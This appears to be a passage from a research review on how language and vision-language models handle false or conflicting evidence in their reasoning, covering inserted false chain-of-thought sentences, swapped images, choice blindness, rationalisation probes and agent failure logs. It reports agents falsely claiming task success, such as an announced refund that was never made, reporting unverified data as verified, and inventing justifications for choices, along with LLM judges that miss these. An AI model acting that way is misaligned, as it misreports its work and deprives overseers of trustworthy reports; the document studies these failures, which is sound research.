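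Difficulty in seeing the picture does not explain the result, because models that had given their unaided answer a probability of at least 0.99 still recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time on average. A model with odds of 99 to 1 on its answer should keep it unless the note is at least 99 times as likely to appear when it is true as when it is false. These models get about 18% of the natural-scene questions wrong unaided, so their notes are probably not that reliable, even if one generously treats a note as independent of the picture. The stated probabilities may be overconfident, but they would have to be badly wrong to justify following the note about half the time.

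The inserted errors are also probably easier to correct than natural ones. Lyu and colleagues kept only facts that the model could read correctly, so a second look at the picture would usually have exposed the error. When a model misreads a picture by itself, it may misread it the same way again.

The last column of the table shows results when the picture was replaced with text containing the same fact, on items that the model could solve in both forms. For natural scenes, the text was a description written without sight of the question. In a subset of 500 items, 110 descriptions left out the relevant detail and needed an extra clause, which may have made the answer too easy to find. On the other 390, the models still recovered about 30 percentage points more often from text than from the picture. On natural scenes, all of the ten models except Qwen3.6-35B did better with text. The models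 can evidently contradict their own first sentence, but they do so much more often when the opposing fact is already in words.

Recovery also depended on how the false sentence was worded. When it began "Looking at the image", average recovery on half of the items fell from 46% to 34% for natural scenes and from 80% to 56% for maths. In one problem, the page showed 2 to the power of 8. MiMo-VL-7B ignored a bare statement that the exponent was 10 and solved the problem correctly, but when the same statement was worded as an observation, the model used 10 and got the answer wrong. A reported observation is better evidence than an unexplained assertion, so a little more trust is reasonable, but nobody had actually looked at the page, and the model could still have checked it.

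Moving the false sentence into the user's message had opposite effects on different models. On a smaller set of natural scenes, Kimi-VL-A3B recovered 17% of the time when the sentence was in its own reasoning and 64% when it came from the user. Gemma-4-26B, which was best at correcting its own reasoning, fell from 84% to 37%. How much a model trusts its own reasoning is therefore separate from how much it defers to a user, and a test of one does not predict the other.

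### Looking without checking

Most of these failures are not rationalisation in the strict sense. In a sample of 3,000 chains of thought, those that ended in the false answer almost never mentioned a conflict with the image. The models went on as if the question were settled, without arguing, for example, that black shorts looked blue in the light. Even when models recovered successfully, more than half the time they used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence.

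Models seem to behave differently when they reason over text alone. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) interrupted models' reasoning at fixed points with paraphrases, random characters, made-up facts and other insertions, then let the same model continue. Lyu and colleagues cite it as showing that models which recover from an inserted error typically point the error out. The paper also found that a change of style alone can make recovery harder.

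Lost attention to the image, one possible explanation for the silence, accounts for at most a small part of the failures. Lyu and colleagues measured how much the models' attention heads attended to the image just after the inserted sentence. In nine of 12 combinations of model and question type, they found no reliable difference between chains that adopted the false statement and chains that recovered. In the other three, recovered chains attended to the image 30% to 36% more. Chains that went wrong also attended to the object in question more than to the rest of the image, though attending to an object doesn't guarantee that the model uses what is there.

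The attempted repairs fit this diagnosis. Doubling the attention to the image in two models changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. Adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" raised recovery on natural scenes by 2 to 15 points in all ten models. But on charts it lowered recovery by 14.5 points for Qwen3.6-35B. The same model's accuracy when the inserted statement was true also fell from 100% to 80%, so a reminder to check can make a model doubt correct information.

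Lyu and colleagues got the best results by training two models on examples of how to check a false statement against the image and correct it in their reasoning. Overall recovery on new items rose from 61% to 88% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70% to 85% for MiMo-VL-7B. Control versions trained on the same items with true statements reached only 70% and 59%, respectively. The benefit extended to the "Looking at the image" wording, which was not in the training data, and accuracy after true statements stayed above 93%. However, training and testing used the same kind of error, one false sentence at the very beginning, and errors that arise halfway through a long argument may be harder to catch.

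### When the picture changes

Models often write that they will check the image again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they do. After a model had finished reasoning about an image, the researchers added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer, and let the model continue. They tested 15 open models on 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics tests.

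The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B, has two versions. The one trained to reason at length fell from 89% under normal conditions to 34% after the picture was swapped, while the one trained to answer more directly fell from 81% to 61%. The normal score seems to come from the original pictures. If the baseline were the score on the replacement pictures, the reasoning version's drop would be about 50 percentage points instead of 55. In every family of models, the reasoning version's score fell more than its counterpart's.

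The drop shows that the sentence about checking rarely leads to a check, since even a brief look at the relevant detail would have revealed the change. It doesn't show that models give their notes about what they saw too much weight in ordinary use, because pictures don't normally change while someone is looking at them and a model has good reason to trust those notes. The reasoning version of the largest model scored 35% when Shi and colleagues swapped the picture at points where the model had written such a sentence by itself, so the inserted wording didn't cause the drop.

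The same model could use the new picture when a new user message asked it to re-examine the image. Its score after a swap then rose from 34% to 85%, and the 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 37% to 67.5%. The request may have hinted that something was wrong, but the model could not have learned the answer from that hint without looking at the new picture.

Attention seems to matter more here than in the experiment with false sentences. A user's request increased attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own promise did, and artificially doubling that attention raised the smaller reasoning model's score from 37% to 55%. The studies may disagree because they tested different models. Another likely reason is that Lyu and colleagues inserted their sentence at the very start, when the model was still attending to the image, whereas Shi and colleagues intervened after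 a complete chain of thought, when attention to it may have faded.

### Two looks that disagree

Models also contradict themselves when experimenters do nothing to induce it. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, examined reasoning by four open models on questions about position, number and fine detail. In 42% of cases, the model gave two incompatible descriptions of the same thing in its chain of thought and withdrew neither. One model wrote that a beach sign pointed left and later that all the signs pointed right. Explicit corrections appeared in only 9% of cases.

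Later looks were no more reliable than earlier ones. From one look to the next, the description changed from right to wrong 4.2% of the time and from wrong to right 4.0% of the time. Yet the models preferred the later description. When a correct description came first and a wrong one later, the final answer agreed with the wrong one in 69% of cases.

That could simply be because the later description reflects an answer the model already preferred. To test the effect of order itself, Ma and colleagues added two descriptions the model had written, one correct and one wrong, to the end of its reasoning in either order and let it answer. In other conditions, they replaced the second description with a true but irrelevant one, or added a notice naming a detail that the model had described inconsistently.

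| Added to the end of the reasoning, in this order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct description, wrong description | 20.9% |
| Wrong description, correct description | 82.8% |
| Correct description, irrelevant description | 89.4% |
| Wrong description, irrelevant description | 13.9% |
| Correct description, wrong description, notice of conflict | 66.6% |
| Wrong description, correct description, notice of conflict | 81.8% |

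Reversing the order changed accuracy by 62 percentage points, although the picture and both descriptions were the same. The earlier description still determined most answers when the other was irrelevant rather than contradictory, so the models could still use it. The notice reduced the effect of order to 15 points, although it did not identify the correct description. In normal writing, a later statement often replaces an earlier one, and the models may be following that convention even when the text does not mark a correction.

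This also helps explain why the first sentence dominated in Lyu and colleagues' experiment and the last sentence dominates here. In both experiments, the model tends to use the most recent statement it has about the relevant detail. The image changes the answer mainly when the model writes down a new reading of it.

Ma and colleagues found that telling the model which detail was in dispute worked better than a general reminder to check for conflicts. They identified the detail with a detector that uses only the text of the reasoning. Telling the model about it raised overall accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. The general reminder raised overall accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered accuracy on cases without a known conflict.

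### Reasons for a word the model did not choose

None of these experiments shows a model inventing a reason, but an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closer. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically called it an accident.

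In the next condition, Lindsey added a pattern to the model's internal activity while it was processing the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The pattern for "bread" was the model's activity when it was about to talk about bread, minus its average activity for other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. In Lindsey's examples, it claimed the word as its own and explained how the sentence had brought it to mind. One explanation was plausible and the model stated it confidently, but the explanation for "bread" was so strange that the model backed away from it.

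Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs, with several controls. An effect counted only if models disowned the prefilled word less often with the matching pattern than with either no pattern or a random other word's pattern. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word did not have the same effect. Lindsey also checked that the models could still copy out the original sentence, to confirm that the pattern had not overwritten it. The effect was strongest in layers slightly past the middle of the model, and larger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the older models tested.

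The model's claim that it meant the word was a fair inference from its altered state, but its explanation was invented. An experimenter had picked the word at random and planted the thought of it, so nothing in the sentence could have caused it. The experiment shows that models can invent such reasons but not how often they do, because Lindsey measured how often they disowned the word instead. Claude Opus 4.1 also has a limited ability to inspect its own state. In a separate test that warned it about injected patterns, it noticed and correctly named them about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials.

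Newer models sometimes notice inserted text even when researchers have not altered their internal activity. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted passages that argued against a model's consistent preferences on trivial questions, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these passages as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. It often returned to its original preference without identifying the passage as foreign. If a model treats some prefilled text as someone else's, prefill experiments could understate how much it trusts its own words.

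### Defending an earlier choice

A model can also stick with a choice that it did make. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice attributed to another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 32.5% when they hid it. When it could see its first answer but received no advice, it never changed its answer.

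The adviser's stated accuracy lets us calculate how confident the model should be after hearing the advice. A model that is 80% sure of its answer and hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should end up 63% sure. Although the models tended to keep an answer that was visible to them, Kumaran and colleagues found that they gave opposing advice much more weight than this kind of calculation justifies, and more than they gave supporting advice.

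Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 15 models from 2025 or earlier to choose the better of two responses and give reasons, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. In people, failure to notice such a switch is called choice blindness. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. They were more likely to accept it when their original preference had been weak.

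DeepSeek-V3 accepted the false claim about its preference in only one of 100 pilot cases. In that case, it had first rejected a response as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred this response, it praised the same text as direct, focused and clear. This invented justification contradicted its original reasons, which were still in the context.

Wu then had the models record their choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 52%, even though its actual choice was still in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six almost always caught the error with or without written reasons. Models can therefore stick to a correct record because they wrote down reasons for it, just as they can stick to a false one. Written reasons give little protection against open pressure. When the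 user stated the model's choice correctly but pushed against it, a typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

Wu ran a version of the experiment with 50 people, who noticed only 9% of the switches. The comparison favours the models, because their earlier choices remained in their context, while the people could no longer see which response they had chosen.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

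The study of post-hoc reasoning found that a model's internal activity can reveal its answer before it writes a chain of thought. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether this activity can also reveal that a hint will change the answer. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. A case counts as "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted option, "resistant" if it keeps an answer other than the hinted one, and "aligned" if it would have picked the hinted option anyway. The analysis excludes chains of thought that mention the hint.

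A probe that read the model's internal activity just before the first word of reasoning could predict which cases would be motivated. Given one motivated case and one other, it ranked them correctly 65% to 82% of the time (guessing would score 50%), depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. When the task was only to separate motivated cases from aligned ones, the early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano reading the complete chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than both.

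The researchers also tracked whether a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured. In one example with Qwen-3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, about chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. This pattern is consistent with the model setting the hint aside while it wrote and returning to it for the answer, but the model may instead have stored the hint mid-reasoning in a form the probe could not read.

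These results show that the outcome is partly predictable, but they do not show that it is fixed. The probes may also be detecting uncertainty, because a model is easier to sway when it is uncertain about a question. Following a hint can be sensible, since one type of hint attributed the answer to an expert, whose opinion is evidence. The reasoning is at fault when it presents the answer as if the hint had played no part. The most effective hint presented the answer as the model's own earlier reply, which the user then asked it to explain.

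### When longer reasoning helps

Writing out the steps helps models with calculation. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) compared answers given with and without written reasoning in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using three older models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 22% to 34%, from 29% to 48% and from 24% to 53%. On a test of common sense, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points in one model and rose by 4 and 14 points in the other two.

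Wan and colleagues looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. The more confident the model was in its answer before reasoning, the shorter its reasoning was and the less it said against the alternatives. Confident wrong answers usually stayed wrong. This is a correlation, and brief reasoning is appropriate when a confident answer is right. But the pattern suggests that reasoning adds most where each step produces something new, as in algebra, and least where the model restates its initial answer.

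Longer reasoning about images can do harm, because each further step may build on an early misreading. Shi and colleagues varied how much of its original reasoning the model kept before the picture changed, and accuracy fell steadily as it kept more. This is the worst case, because all of that reasoning was about the wrong picture. But models do not seem to correct their misreadings during longer ordinary reasoning either. The later looks at the image that Ma and colleagues studied were no more accurate than the first, even in chains of thought with eight looks.

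Asking a model to reason step by step over all its inputs is therefore a doubtful substitute for having it read each one separately, at least when the inputs include a picture. The extra steps help most when the model has already read the evidence correctly. An agent can also note a conflict in its chain of thought and carry on without addressing it.

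## Do agents act on warning signs in their own records?

On a long task, an agent accumulates tool results, plans and notes, any of which can contradict another. In a small example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes placed it in a bathroom and described a metal pot with an unknown substance inside. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the room but left the claim about the pot in its notes through several more updates, even though it kept observing that the pot was empty.

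Wang and colleagues counted what agents did with contrary evidence in 95 failed runs (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, November 2026). Their counts suggest that agents overlook such evidence more often than they explain it away.

### Contrary evidence in 95 failed runs

The runs come from two public collections of failures by teams of agents answering questions or writing programs. Wang and colleagues left out seven very long records and coded as many of the others as their budget allowed, in batches formed by length, not content. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the whole record and followed a written protocol. It located the earliest error that led to the failure, looked for anything before the failure that contradicted this error, and noted what the agents did about that evidence. It had to tie each event to a specific step so that a reader could check it.

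In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained contrary evidence before the failure showed. Agents acted on it in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In the remaining run, presumably no agent saw it. In one of the 19 runs where agents acknowledged the evidence but carried on, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

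Agents explained the evidence away in writing in at most 19 of the 68 runs, since doing so requires mentioning it. The true number is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues did not separate agents that reinterpreted the evidence from agents that simply overrode it. The gym case looks like overriding, since the agent gave no reason why simulated distances were acceptable. In some of the 41 runs where agents did not mention the evidence, they may have reinterpreted it without writing that down.

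Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the agent fell back into the same loop.

These figures depend on a model's coding, and no person has independently coded the same runs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Claude's choice of the original error fell within one step of theirs 59% of the time. That comparison doesn't test the coding of what the agents did with the evidence. The coder also knew that each run had failed, which can make a warning sign seem more obvious than it was to an agent partway through.

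A larger limitation is that the sample contains only failures. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects its course, the run will often succeed and be left out of the sample. Suppose agents met contrary evidence in 500 runs and corrected the error in 432. The remaining 68 could look exactly like the runs in this study, even though agents acted on the evidence 86% of the time. The comparison between silence and acknowledgement is somewhat more reliable, but agents that mention a problem probably recover more often, so failed runs are likely to overstate how often agents stay silent too.

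In about 16 of the runs, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software printed an answer that no agent had written. Some of these agents may have had little time to use the evidence.

Zhang and Li avoided this selection by altering datasets themselves and counting every run. Their agents often noticed that the evidence had been removed or reversed but kept the original answer. In just 41% of cases, the Claude agents answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed it when it was reversed.

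### Solutions that agents leave unopened

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use helpful information they did not expect. They put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, either as a file called "solution.sh" or as a command described in the help text. They recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether the agent opened or ran it. The table gives the range across three models.

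| Set of tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which the agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

On AppWorld, the help text included the words "returns the complete solution to this task" to describe the command. On software repairs, one model opened the file in only 7% of runs, even when the filename included a statement that it held the solution to this specific task and an instruction to read it first.

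The researchers had a language model classify the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but left it alone. GLM-4.7's reasoning never mentioned the solution in 76% of these runs on Terminal-Bench and in more than 98% on both AppWorld and SWE-Bench. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% on Terminal-Bench, 78% on AppWorld and 97% on SWE-Bench. Some mentions were slight, as when one agent listed "solution" among a dozen available apps and went straight on to the phone app. No agent wrote that it suspected a trap, and at most 5% said they preferred to solve the task themselves.

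This experiment, which did not start from failures, supports the finding that silence is common. But a solution file is not an anomaly, because it contradicts nothing the agent believes. An agent may also have good reason to do the work instead of copying an answer, even if it does not write that reason down.

The agents could use the file when prompted. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, a message asking it to reflect on what it had just seen raised the share of runs that used the solution from 37% to 53%, and an explicit instruction to run the file raised it to 95%. More reasoning also increased the share, from 11% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest.

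Agents speak up more often when a tool itself fails. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools either report an error or return a plausible but wrong value, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents flagged the reported errors in 91% of trials and the wrong values in 59%. But the wrong values usually arrived by the second step, before the agent had much of a record or a settled plan to defend.

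### Results that an agent cannot interpret

An agent may read a result carefully and still not realise that it contradicts anything. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. Agents could raise, lower or block gene activity and observe the effects. They then had to name the fault and propose a repair. The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which results counted against which diagnosis.

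Most of the organisms had a rival explanation that fitted the first symptoms but that an experiment could rule out. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions with these organisms, but named the true fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested the gene G008 in three ways, and each result matched the prediction for the true fault, not G008. Fourteen experiments later, it still named G008 as the fault. Its repair worked because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so a test that checked only the repair would have passed the agent.

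To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the same 43 session records with varying amounts of help. When the prompt listed the two rival causes and what each one predicted for every experiment, the models chose the right cause 88% to 100% of the time, so they could find the decisive result in a full record. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%.

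The missing step is working out how probable a result would be under each hypothesis, which a likelihood ratio requires. A model that cannot do this cannot tell how strongly a result counts against its diagnosis. Some agents in the failed runs may have said nothing about the contrary evidence for the same reason, having read it without seeing what it implied. The models also made the opposite mistake of reading too much into results. When two causes predicted nearly the same result, most models recognised less than half the time that the result could not distinguish between them, and usually picked the cause whose prediction was numerically closer.

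### Agents that invent an explanation

Agents sometimes explain evidence away on long tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that was running a simulation of atoms and gave the program a folder instead of the file it needed. The agent blamed the resulting problems on the heating rate and revised none of its six hypotheses through three errors. Another agent noted that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It kept the molecule as its final answer without explaining the difference, so it overrode the evidence rather than explaining it away.

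Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, report that their automated research system both overlooked warning signs and explained them away. In one project, a simulated robot never touched its target in 1,280 trials, and the system missed this because every trial reported normal completion. In another, a programming error reversed the rewards in a search algorithm, so the algorithm pursued the worst option at every step. When asked about the poor results, the system attributed them to the algorithm's ordinary tendency to explore, without checking the rewards. Sun and colleagues do not say how often either failure occurred.

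The false account of the search algorithm came in reply to a request for an explanation. Such a request may encourage rationalisation, because a model asked to explain something will usually produce an explanation.

### Explaining a controller with corrupted readings

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied language models whose only task was to explain a program's actions. The program tracked demand on the German power grid and adjusted generation, and a model wrote one sentence about each action. They used three older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini.

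The researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten time steps. The program's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations flagged anything wrong, and each justified the program's action. At the last corrupted step, GPT-4o called the increase in generation "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", although the uptick existed only in the false readings.

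It is unclear whether the models should have caught this. Raval and colleagues note that they did not run a simple statistical detector on the same readings. If such a detector would also have missed the shift, the models' failure to flag it reveals little about them. At the step GPT-4o described, the reading was 480 megawatts above the forecast, while the program's average error under normal conditions was about 400. The models also saw only one time step at a time, and their instructions were to focus on practical implications and "not the math".

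A second test comes closer to rationalisation. For each model, the researchers selected 20 cases in which the program had changed generation in the wrong direction, judging by how demand then moved and by a better option in the program's own planning. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models described the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast, and they cited correct figures. However, the researchers had asked why the program chose the action, which is a request for a justification. They did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data, and they regard their rates as upper bounds.

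### Judges that accept a claim of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. For example, an airline agent might announce a $686 refund when the database contains none. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 ended with a false claim of success. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its chain of thought, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

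Advani then gave 295 of these records to five LLM judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's final message, compared with 0.58 when it could read everything. With only about 200 records in this comparison, the difference could be due to chance. Giving the judge the full task specification did not raise its score further.

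The agents' wording affected how the judges rated failed runs, some of which ended with a false claim of success and others with an admission of failure. A judge that knew the true outcomes would be equally suspicious of both groups and score 0.5. The actual scores were between 0.18 and 0.30, because the judges usually rated the false claims as closer to success. Like the judges shown an earlier score, they gave weight to someone else's verdict on the work. Some weight is reasonable, since 82% of the customer-service runs succeeded and a confident message was probably true more often than not. But it is a mistake to keep trusting the message when the record shows no action that could have made it true.

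Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where agents record their own success or failure in a database. The judges saw only the sequence of actions, with no closing message. The best score was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges took longer and more complex sequences as a sign of success, even when no action had changed anything. But this test compared false successes with admitted failures, so a judge that correctly rejected every run would also have scored about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.37, are more informative because they mean it tended to rate the false successes as more complete. Its score was lowest when the prompt explained that reading data alone cannot complete a task that requires a change.

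The records contain usable signs of false success. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labelled customer-service runs, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If reviewers could check one run in ten, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier mostly learns the vocabulary of a particular setting. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa, its average score fell to 0.67, barely above the best judge's.

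## Does reading each input separately help?

Separate reading controls which copy of a model sees each input, and when. In code review, one copy might read the changed code and record how suspicious a deleted permission check looks. A second copy would then read the programmer's note saying that the check has moved. The note still counts as evidence, but it can't change the first copy's judgement.

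Recording the first judgement stops a reviewer from deciding, after reading the note, that the deletion was never very suspicious. But whoever reads the note last still has to decide how far to trust it, and could treat it as if it were an independent test.

### A witness and an arbiter

Lai and Huang directly tested whether reading each input separately helps, using 499 AI-generated pictures of unexpected scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a short answer based on what the picture shows, and a false sentence describing an ordinary version of the scene.

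The procedure makes two calls to the same model. In the first call the model acts as a witness. It receives the picture and the question, describes what it sees, and states its confidence from 0 to 1. In the second call it acts as an arbiter, which receives the question, the sentence and the witness's report. In symbols:

W = LLM(V, Q, P_w), with C kept out of the witness's context

A = LLM(Q, C, W, P_a)

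V is the picture, Q the question, C the accompanying sentence, W the witness's report and A the final answer. P_w and P_a are the instructions for the witness and the arbiter. The two inputs are kept separate by giving C only to the arbiter, in the second line. V appears only in the first line, so the arbiter cannot check the report against the picture.

Lai and Huang instruct the arbiter to trust the witness if its confidence is above 0.7 and its report contradicts the sentence. If confidence is below 0.4, or the witness could not see the relevant detail, the arbiter may rely on the sentence or on general knowledge. In between, it should weigh the report against the sentence but favour the report. The prompt states these thresholds, but no code enforces them. The thresholds may also matter little in practice. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lai and Huang simulated a system that used the arbiter's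 answer when the witness's confidence met a cutoff and the joint reading's answer otherwise. Moving the cutoff between 0 and 0.85 barely changed accuracy, because the witness's confidence was nearly always high.

The table shows how often each model's answer matched the picture when the sentence was false.

| Model | Joint reading | Witness's report alone | Witness sees the sentence, then arbiter | Witness does not see the sentence, then arbiter |
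|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

### Staging, withholding and arbitration

GPT-5.1 improved from 7.9% to 84.2%, but withholding the sentence from the witness accounts for only part of that gain. The difference between the last two columns of the table measures this part, since both setups use two calls and the same arbiter. Withholding the sentence raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 percentage points and four other models' scores by between 3.5 and 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2 points. These differences may overstate the effect of seeing the sentence, because the witness that saw it also had instructions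 suggesting that it use the text to help identify objects, and some of the harm may have come from that suggestion.

The arbiter's contribution is the difference in score between the witness's report alone and the full procedure. It was 34.5 points for GPT-5.1 and ranged from 19.7 to 44.1 across the six models. Part of this gain comes from editing, because the "report alone" column scores the witness's description as if it were an answer. In one case, Kimi-K2.5's witness correctly reported that an ancient warrior had an electric guitar but then mentioned the usual spears, swords and shields. The arbiter shortened this to "electric guitar". Lai and Huang acknowledge that they cannot separate this kind of editing from weighing the evidence.

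Staging means splitting the work into two calls. With the sentence visible throughout, staging raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by about 56 points over joint reading, more than either of the other differences. But the instructions changed too, and they seem to matter more than the number of calls. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8% in another two-call version, in which the first call described the picture and the second answered from the description and the sentence, with no guidance about conflicts except to use its "best judgment". It scored 73.5% in a single call that asked it to list the visual evidence, list the text's claims, say whether they conflicted, and then answer from the picture. That prompt achieved 66 of the 76 points of improvement without withholding anything.

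The instructions probably mattered so much because of how Gemini had worded the questions. One question is what utensil people typically use to eat soup from a bowl, and the test counts "fork" as correct because the picture shows a fork. A model that replies "spoon" has answered the question as written. Lietzow and colleagues would have marked that kind of answer right in the experiment with blue strawberries. The arbiter's instructions remove the ambiguity by specifying that the question is about this particular picture instead of what is typical. The joint prompt only instructs the model to prefer the picture if it conflicts with the text.

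GPT-5.1's results with true sentences support this explanation. GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8% in a joint reading even when the sentence correctly described the odd scene, so false text cannot be the reason for that low score. Under the same prompt, replacing the true sentence with a false one lowered the score by a further 10 points. Much of GPT-5.1's apparent failure to notice the oddity therefore probably came from reading the question literally, and much of the improvement came from clarifying the question.

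### Where joint reading did better

Kimi-K2.5 did better when the witness could see the false sentence. Full separation still scored higher than joint reading for this model, 58.8% to 49.3%, but it raised the share of answers that agreed with the false sentence from 23% to 29%. Lai and Huang suggest that even a false sentence can help some models make sense of an unusual scene. For example, a sentence about a warrior with a shield at least identifies the figure as a warrior.

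Qwen3-Instruct did better with joint reading than with any two-call version. Once the work was split, withholding the sentence helped slightly, so the drop must have come from the split itself. As the witness, the model often lost details that it reported correctly in a joint reading, describing a rabbit-shaped tag as "rectangular or square" and a cricket as a grasshopper or katydid. The arbiter could not recover these details because it was not given the picture. Separation also lowered Qwen3-Instruct's score by 11 points when the sentence was irrelevant to the picture.

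Lai and Huang repeated the test on 100 of the pictures with text written by GPT-4o. Separate reading again raised GPT-5.1's accuracy, from 68% to 85%, but it lowered Qwen3-Instruct's from 84% to 68%, Kimi-K2.5's from 88% to 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 89% to 85%, although with 100 pictures a four-point drop could be chance. When GPT-5.1 read pictures together with true sentences, it scored 93% if GPT-4o had written the sentences and 17.8% if Gemini had. The two sets of text evidently differ in more than how persuasive their false sentences are, so the original 7.9% is weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 handles misleading text in general.

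A more basic limitation is that the picture is always right in this test, and the arbiter's instructions favour it. A system that described pictures well and ignored all text would get full marks. The test therefore doesn't measure how much separate reading reduces accuracy when the witness misreads the picture and the text is correct. In *MC-CXR*, the models labelled only about a quarter of the chest X-rays correctly from the image alone, so an arbiter that trusted every confident witness would discard many good notes. Lai and Huang warn against treating preference for the image as a general rule. A stronger test would mix cases where the picture is right with cases where the text is right, without telling the arbiter which to expect.

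### Documents read one at a time

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search system has retrieved, and they usually read all the documents together. Processing them separately goes back at least to Izacard and Grave's Fusion-in-Decoder (2021), a specially designed model that encoded each passage by itself and combined them only while writing the answer. *To Isolate or to Score?* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested a version that needs only prompts. Small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered the question from one document at a time, and the final answer was chosen by vote.

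In one version, the system picked documents at random and gave each answer an equal vote. In the fuller version, three copies of the model first scored every document. The system then kept the five best and gave more weight to answers from higher-scoring documents. The researchers tried both versions on ordinary trivia questions and on questions whose documents contradicted one another.

| Model and questions | All documents together | Random documents, one at a time | Best-scoring documents, one at a time |
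|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory documents | 13.9% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 29.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
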